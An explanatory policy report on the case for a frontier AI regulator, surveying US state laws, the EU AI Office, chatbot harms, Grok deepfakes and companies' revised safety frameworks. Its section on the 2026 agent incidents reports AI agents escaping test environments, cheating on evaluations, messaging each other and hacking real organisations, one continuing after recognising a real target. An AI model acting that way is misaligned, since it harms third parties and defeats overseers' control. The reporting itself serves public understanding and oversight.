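# Should governments create a dedicated regulator for frontier AI? The cases from present harms and from long-term risk

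## What would a frontier AI regulator be, and what do governments have today?

A frontier AI regulator would be a permanent public body with legal power over the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, called frontier developers, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The regulator would make rules for them, inspect them and enforce compliance. As of December 2026, the United States has no such body at the federal level. The European Union comes closer with its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers in August, and California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that gives part of this work to a state department.

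"Most capable" is too loose a definition for a statute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that lawmakers could burden relatively benign models by drawing the line too broadly, or miss dangerous ones by drawing it too narrowly. The American states have settled on the amount of computation used in training. California's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), including later fine-tuning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a top AI chip from 2023, would need about 3,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 of them would need about four months. The law's heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above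 $500 million. California's legislators knew that computation is a stand-in for ability, and they told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year.

The state laws guard against catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must occur in a single incident, the definition excludes a chatbot that harms many users one at a time.

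### The powers a regulator can hold

Setting standards means writing binding rules on matters a statute leaves open. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which states the risks a company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk, but no official can prescribe how good the framework has to be. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms, and that California has no realistic way to get more out of the company. An agency with rulemaking power could set a minimum standard and raise it later without new legislation.

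A regulator can also require companies to submit regular reports (every quarter, for example), give notice of accidents within days, and answer specific requests for information. The weakness is that the companies write the answers. Inspection partly addresses this, because officials, or auditors acting for them, read the records and test the models themselves. Inspecting well is expensive because inspectors have to understand systems that few people outside the companies understand, and the companies pay such people far more than governments do.

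Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before a specified step, usually the release of a model. It shifts the burden of proof from the government, which would otherwise have to show that a model is dangerous in order to stop its release, to the developer, which must show that the model is safe enough. Delay then works against the developer. Drug approval works this way, and Bullock reports that senior officials in the Trump administration talked in 2026 of a mandatory scheme for frontier models patterned on the Food and Drug Administration.

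Fines deter companies only if they are large relative to revenue and likely to be imposed, so it matters whether the agency can impose them itself or has to win a lawsuit first. An order to halt can require a company to withdraw a released model, stop training one, or stop using one internally. Legislators have been reluctant to adopt anything similar. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement.

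Several kinds of body do part of this work without being regulators. A testing institute measures what models can do, sometimes with more skill than a regulator would have, but it depends on developers to provide the models and cannot punish anyone for a bad result. A coordinating office, typically a small staff close to a president or prime minister, tries to get existing agencies to act consistently, but the agencies keep the legal powers. An industry self-regulatory body writes rules for its own members, who fund it and can leave unless the law requires membership. There are also mixed forms, and the important one in the American debate is the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that would assess developers' safety practices under a government licence. Policymakers increasingly see it as a middle ground between self-assessment and direct government review, according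 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### The arguments in brief

The present-harms case starts from injuries that have already happened and from how the companies behave now. Built In, a technology trade site, mentions teenagers who took their own lives after talking to a chatbot, and wrongful arrests that followed from biased facial recognition. An example closer to the frontier came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Supporters conclude that the companies will not police themselves. But facial recognition is not frontier AI, and a chatbot can do harm regardless of how much computation went into its model, so supporters have to explain why the remedy is a regulator for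 frontier developers in particular.

The long-term-risk case concerns catastrophes that more capable AI systems could cause, and much of it is about preparing for them. Bullock, a lawyer who works on AI safety, argues that AI may have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, possibly within two. Heavy regulation may then be necessary, and only the federal government has the resources and constitutional standing to carry it out. Since agencies cannot build the expertise in days or even months, Bullock concludes that Congress should begin now. This argument doesn't require a firm date for the danger, only a fair chance of it and agencies that are slow to build expertise. But acting early means acting on thin evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an evidence dilemma, because early rules may entrench ineffective policy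 but late ones may leave society exposed.

Others object to both, arguing that the law should regulate dangerous capabilities and uses, or the infrastructure behind them, rather than companies. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) reports that in December 2024 a bipartisan task force of the House of Representatives favoured rules for each sector and use, such as how medical providers use AI to treat patients, over one broad framework. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), who write for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argue that states should police harmful uses within their borders and leave the national market to Congress. Other critics would control the chips and data centres needed to train a frontier model, since physical goods are easier to count than lines of code. Somebody would still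 have to enforce such laws, so the dispute is partly about whether existing agencies could.

### What exists in December 2026

The US body closest to a frontier AI regulator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. It tests AI models and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, which is not a regulatory agency. CSIS reports that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release. An executive order of June 2026 set up another voluntary programme, through which companies can give the government early access to their models. CAISI may therefore learn that a model is dangerous before the public does, but it cannot write binding rules, fine anyone or compel a developer to submit a model.

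Britain's AI Security Institute is the same kind of body. The government founded it in 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, to do research and testing. It gave the institute no legal powers over developers, so the institute needed companies' consent to access their models.

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". The Commission imposes the fines itself, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice. It does not license models before release. CSIS found that the European rules cover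 more models than any US state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

The Commission has yet to use these powers against a frontier developer in formal proceedings, but the summer's break-outs may lead it to do so. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, partly to learn whether their agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was already investigating. Stanciuc writes that Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January, and that a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The AI Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought they could still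 count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts had questioned that reading in October. This matters because a regulator that can act only once a model is on sale has no power over what the model does inside the company before then.

Under all three American state laws, companies devise and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, called this design "trust but verify". So far, the public checking is much less developed than the self-regulation and disclosure.

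California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Besides the safety framework, a large developer must publish a report with each new model that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessments of models it uses internally. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger. The most effective clause may be the one that makes it an offence for a large developer to break its own framework, which makes the company's commitments legally binding.

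California's law gives the state weak enforcement powers. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, but it cannot inspect a developer or halt a model. Only the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty, in court. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The European maximum for the same company would be at least fifteen times higher. The law also defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law therefore probably did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to report the summer's break-outs, unless the break-outs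 injured someone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of this, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Its main addition is an office inside the Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations, including new reporting requirements, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will fund the office through a levy, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and must file ownership statements. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Of the American bodies with duties towards frontier developers, this office looks most like a small regulator. However, Bullock doubts that a state financial agency can regulate Californian software companies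 as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. From 2028 it will require a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete over who causes their clients the least trouble, and the law gives the state no explicit rulemaking power to stop this. From January 2027 large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee. Under the engrossed text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, they may not develop or operate a frontier model in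 the state without a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the developer does not have to show that its model is safe.

John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute. He would begin with compulsory disclosure, because he thinks detailed rules could not keep pace with AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to respond to the laws by complying with the strictest common standard, which would make it a national standard in practice.

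| Body | Make rules | Demand information | Inspect or test | License | Fine | Order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | No | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK), as founded | No | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Code of practice and guidance | Yes | Yes | No | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict market access |
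| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Only to recognise equivalent federal rules | Fixed reports | No | No | Attorney General, in court: up to $1 million | No |
| Office in the Department of Financial Services (New York, from 2027) | Yes | Fixed reports, and can add more | No | No, but developers must file | Attorney General: up to $1 million, then $3 million. Office: $1,000 a day over filings | No |
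| Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (Illinois, from 2027) | No explicit power | Fixed reports | Private auditors, from 2028 | No, but developers must file and pay | Attorney General, in court: up to $1 million, then $3 million. Agency: $1,000 a day over filings | No |

No American body in the table can order a halt, but in June 2026 the federal government in effect forced Anthropic's frontier model Fable 5 off the market by applying export controls to it.

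## Which present-day harms are offered as grounds for a regulator?

Supporters of giving a public body such powers often begin with harms that AI systems have already caused. They point mainly to deaths after long conversations with chatbots, sexual deepfakes, fraud and hacking, and discrimination and surveillance. A serious harm does not necessarily justify a frontier regulator. For each one, it matters whether the harm arose from the frontier model itself or from a product built on a model, whether existing law already covers it, and which of a regulator's powers would have prevented it.

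### What the incident counts measure

Advocates often cite the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a broader monitor that gathers incidents automatically. AI News reported that this monitor counted 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. The totals therefore depend heavily on who counts the incidents and how.

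Neither count measures the rate of harm. The database relies on public reports, so it probably misses many incidents, especially in places with little media coverage, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that there is no agreed standard for a "serious" one. A rise could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists write about it more. Editors also keep adding old events. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new entries from May to July 2026, a pace of nearly 600 a year, but some came from working through older reporting. MIT's tracker uses language models to classify the entries, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that these models occasionally invent details.

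The counts also don't reflect the scale of each incident. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) is one entry covering about three million images, and a single wrongful arrest can also be one entry. For deciding whether to create a frontier regulator, the databases are more useful as sources of individual cases than as statistics, because their yearly totals combine incidents involving frontier models with those involving facial recognition and other AI systems.

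### Deaths and self-harm

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. Her case produced the only substantive ruling in a chatbot suit that Moen (2026) could trace for *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app maker's compilation of the court record. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties then settled on undisclosed terms, and in October 2026 Garcia and three other sets of plaintiffs dropped their suits for good. The company filed for bankruptcy the same month. Moen writes that, as of 25 October, no court had found any chatbot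 company liable for a death or an injury.

Newer suits name OpenAI. Seven from November 2025 claim that it released GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, despite internal warnings that the model was "dangerously sycophantic", meaning far too ready to agree with users, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) sued on behalf of a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT, and of two people who, it says, became psychotic after using the chatbot for months. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. By December, San Francisco's Superior Court had 33 coordinated cases against the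 company, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

These are all still allegations. Transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote but not whether the person would have lived without it, and ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide whatever it wrote. Tech Justice Law states that the police found no family or emotional cause for the 15-year-old's death, which makes the chatbot a more plausible cause but doesn't prove it was one. There is better evidence of what the products did. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI quotes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce the behaviour, but he tried after the company had added safeguards.

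Character.AI's alleged failures were largely product failures, and its maker was not a frontier developer. A company heading for bankruptcy is also unlikely to have had enough revenue to fall under the heavier duties of California's SB 53. The OpenAI cases are more closely tied to frontier AI. Sycophancy develops during a model's training, so other apps that use the model are likely to inherit it, although age limits and parental controls are still part of the app.

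Existing law seems to apply to both companies. The families have brought product-liability claims, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general sued it on 14 October. In the October suits, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). No court has yet ruled on these suits.

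Standard-setting is the power most likely to have prevented some of these deaths. A regulator could have required reliable age checks, and tests of how a model treats a distressed user over weeks of conversation. Mandatory incident reports might have revealed a pattern before the lawsuits did. Licensing would have helped only if the examiners had looked for this kind of harm. An examiner checking whether GPT-4o could help build a weapon would probably have approved it. The American state laws also miss this kind of harm, because they define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident.

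### Sexual deepfakes

The harm involving Grok is much better measured. Grok, xAI's chatbot, has a public account on X, Elon Musk's social network. In the last days of 2025, users began asking it to undress real women and children in photographs. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated that there were about three million sexualised images of men, women and children, including more than 23,000 of children. The estimate for children is based on 101 images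 in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. The group also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material, but the group's definition is too broad to support that. Even the lower estimate is large compared with one of the largest forums for such fakes, which held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

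Software that undresses people in photographs existed long before Grok's image editor, and it doesn't require a frontier model. But in late 2025 X put the editor inside its social network, so a stranger could alter someone's photo and share the result in the same place. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November 2026. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), the states allege that executives allowed such images to gain market share and that the companies removed safeguards that were standard in the industry. X's safety team replied that users had deliberately got around its protections. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

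Plenty of law applies:

- Virginia and Oregon rely on ordinary consumer-protection statutes, with penalties of up to $2,500 and $25,000 for each wilful violation, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.
- The federal Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the victim's request, and victims can report those that don't to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains.
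- A British member of Parliament, Jess Asato, is suing xAI under privacy and data-protection law. Her lawyers call it the first use of privacy law directly against an AI developer, as InternetUA (2026) relayed from Reuters.
- The EU's Digital Services Act obliges X to assess the risks of its own service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three yearly reports mentioned Grok as a risk.

The laws have gaps, though, and enforcement is slow. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on 12 January but announced in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app (Ofcom, 2026). The Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other and what they find through search, so it does not cover a private exchange with a chatbot. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, but its *Investigation into X Internet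 Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October.

Legislators have responded with bans. The EU's ban on "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. xAI has sued to block a similar law in Minnesota. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law and has no sympathy for Grok, agrees with the company that the law is too broad to be constitutional.

Inspecting the safeguards before launch could have prevented much of this, and a fast order to suspend the image editor could have cut it short. X significantly reduced the number of images on 8 January just by limiting the feature to some paying users. But a regulator that reviews new frontier models might never have looked at Grok's editor, because X was adding a feature to a social network. The regulator would also need authority over significant changes to products.

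### Fraud and hacking

Fraudsters use AI largely to impersonate people. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be his colleagues but were all deepfakes. Cloning a face or a voice takes far less computation than training a frontier model, and fraud is already a crime, so a frontier regulator would add little here. The FTC is focusing instead on the platforms' role in scams, and in September 2026 it asked for comments on updating its rule against impersonating governments and businesses to address that role, according to Newsroom America.

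Hacking depends more directly on the frontier model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort them, sometimes for more than $500,000. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which has the logs and decides what to publish, but the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing story about its own product. A weaker model could not have done as much of the work, and only the developer could have noticed the misuse as it happened.

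Criminal law can punish a hacker if the police find him, but it generally doesn't apply to a developer that neither knew of the crime nor intended it. To help fill this gap, a regulator could test a model's hacking skill before release, set a minimum standard for monitoring customers, and require reports of serious misuse. These powers would make such crimes harder but not impossible, because criminals can also run models whose weights are public, without any company monitoring their use. The state suits against OpenAI also cite agents that broke out of test environments, and Iowa's has a separate count about how the company tests them.

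### Discrimination and surveillance

Some of the best-documented cases have the weakest connection to frontier AI. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after facial-recognition software wrongly matched his driving-licence photo to a shop's security footage. Both the error and its consequence are on record, unlike in most chatbot cases. But the software was a narrow tool that predated today's chatbots, and the police chose to rely on it. Existing law also provided a remedy. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city settled and restricted arrests based on such matches. In 2023, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

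Surveillance raises a somewhat different problem because much of it is legal. Our World in Data mentions American prisons that use AI to monitor inmates' calls. General-purpose models could make such monitoring cheaper, since they can read and summarise far more private communication than human staff. A regulator could require developers to refuse certain customers or uses, but a law that limits what police and agencies may collect would work whichever software they bought.

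### From these harms to a regulator

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, is among the best-known advocates of regulation based on present-day harms. *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), which it wrote with two other advocacy groups, calls for governments to enforce existing laws vigorously and add simple, clear prohibitions. It also calls for companies to have to prove, at each stage from development to use, that their systems are not harmful. This last demand supports the case for a regulator, since somebody has to judge the proof. The reasoning is that a company can put a product in front of millions of people before anyone outside the company understands it, and the victims then have to show what went wrong.

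Progressives in Congress have similar worries but propose a wider range of laws. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told Semafor that people should not lose their freedoms because of AI (*Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push*, 2026). He wants to strengthen data privacy, limit AI surveillance, and stop the government from buying personal data through brokers. The caucus's proposals also include a tax on AI to pay for jobs and a ban on superintelligence. Only the ban clearly requires someone to monitor frontier developers, since the privacy measures would mostly bind government agencies and data companies.

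This supports the objection that consumer, privacy and product law are the right tools for most of these harms. The attorneys general are using consumer statutes that long predate chatbots, and Garcia's suit survived on product liability. Vergnolle questions whether Europe should add new provisions before it vigorously enforces those it has. An agency whose authority begins at 10²⁶ operations would also have had no power over Character.AI, most nudification apps or the software that misidentified Williams. To cover them all, it would need expertise in adolescent psychology and police procedure as well as in AI.

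Supporters reply that the developer controls the cause these harms share. Thousands of apps may run on one model, and the companies behind them cannot retrain it or see how it behaves elsewhere. If it flatters suicidal users or helps criminals break into hospitals, the developer can correct that once, for everybody, whereas lawsuits deal with one product at a time and arrive after the injury. Garcia's took two years and ended without a verdict. (Whether the threat of such suits makes companies careful in advance is a separate question.)

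The reply is convincing for hacking and fairly convincing for ChatGPT, where the alleged defect lies partly in the model. It is less convincing for Grok, where xAI controlled the model but the worst decisions concerned the product. It fails for voice cloning and facial recognition, because frontier developers don't control the cause. So the present harms support a regulator with authority over widely used chatbots and agents, including the products that developers build on their own models. This regulator would differ from one that enforces laws like SB 53, and it would cover some companies far from the frontier.

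## What do the AI companies' own practices show?

The other part of the present-harms case is the companies' own conduct. Much of the evidence concerns what happened to promises they made in their safety frameworks.

### How a safety framework works

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one.

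A framework consists mainly of if-then commitments. The company chooses which severe risks to track, such as help with making biological weapons. For each risk, it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its current safeguards would no longer be enough. It tests its models during development, and if one reaches the threshold, the company has to add stronger safeguards before going further. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards called ASL-3, mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. These included classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers.

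The company sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also rewrite the framework. Some revision is sensible, because the first frameworks were written when models were little more than chat programs. But a company might relax a commitment just when it becomes expensive to keep.

### What the companies promised and changed

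Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each "walked back or worked around" their own commitments in the past two years. The paper, by Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball, doesn't list the cases, but the companies' documents support the claim for Anthropic and OpenAI, and partly for Google DeepMind.

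Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Many of its plans for future safeguards are now goals that the company describes as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

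Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer call the risk low, but these tests didn't show that the risk was high. The federal government had done little about AI safety, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition". In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing.

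Anthropic's published version history (2026) contains smaller examples. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it made what it called a minor revision, amending a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders.

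Other revisions made the policy stricter. Version 3.0 requires a public report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, and outside review of these reports in some circumstances. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nevertheless think Anthropic broke its commitments.

OpenAI used to say that it would not release a model with more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 it revised its framework to allow releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards (Fortune, 2025). It would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The first change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The second is a retreat, because it lets a less careful competitor lower OpenAI's standard.

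OpenAI also stopped specifically evaluating how persuasive its models are, although recent ones had reached medium risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its terms of service and by monitoring use. The same update added categories for models that could copy themselves or hide their abilities. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it wanted to focus on the risks that matter most and set stronger requirements for reducing them.

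In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching its own framework by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards the framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work alone for long periods. A commitment is much weaker if the company that made it can settle such disputes by interpreting its own text.

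The evidence against Google DeepMind is more mixed. Under its first framework, from May 2024, it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, Google added that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Its reason was that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry uses them. But version 3.1, from April 2026, is stricter in other ways. Google now tracks some risks earlier and has committed to a higher security standard against misuse, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

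### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. They were trying to cheat on the test, which had 898 problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. They obtained some private data and many credentials from Hugging Face, and also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. A few agents refused to take part.

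OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for each other. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and OpenAI resumed testing after repairs. By 11 July, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

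Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on 16 July. It knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role two days later. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. It later found that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

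OpenAI then isolated its test environments more strictly and extended the monitoring to all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. Staff who receive a top-level alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold. The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

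OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. It found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. The models did not have to break out, because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access open by mistake, although the models had been told there was none. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) therefore describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. This fairly describes much of what happened, but one model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. The newest of the three models stopped by itself when it realised its target was real.

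Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, contacted the organisations four days later, and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic promised more monitoring and stricter checks of its testing partners, and said it was discussing an outside review with METR.

Google had a similar case. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known incident of this kind involving Google's AI. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AISI, also mentions an incident during the institute's own tests.

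The models at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been trying to complete their assigned tests rather than pursuing their own goals, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That is somewhat reassuring about the models. It is less reassuring about the companies, which knew they were testing hacking ability and switched off or left out many of the safeguards they use for customers. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley called OpenAI's test and its response "reckless". House members unveiled a "kill switch" bill within two days of OpenAI's disclosure.

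In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several weaknesses in how OpenAI had monitored its internal agents up to July. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated this.

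### Late reports, whistleblowers and grades

The companies have been inconsistent about publishing their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a summary of its safety tests about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a pledge made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Google said it was keeping its public commitments. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. California's reporting duty, now in force, would not cover a model outside the law's definition of a frontier model.

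Whistleblowers have revealed more about AI companies' secrecy than about specific dangers. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing employees to agree not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms, and whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether the company's agreements had illegally discouraged people from going to regulators. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. His warning is serious, but it is a prediction, not evidence that Anthropic broke a rule. Anthropic has published a policy that lets employees report breaches of its framework and protects them from retaliation.

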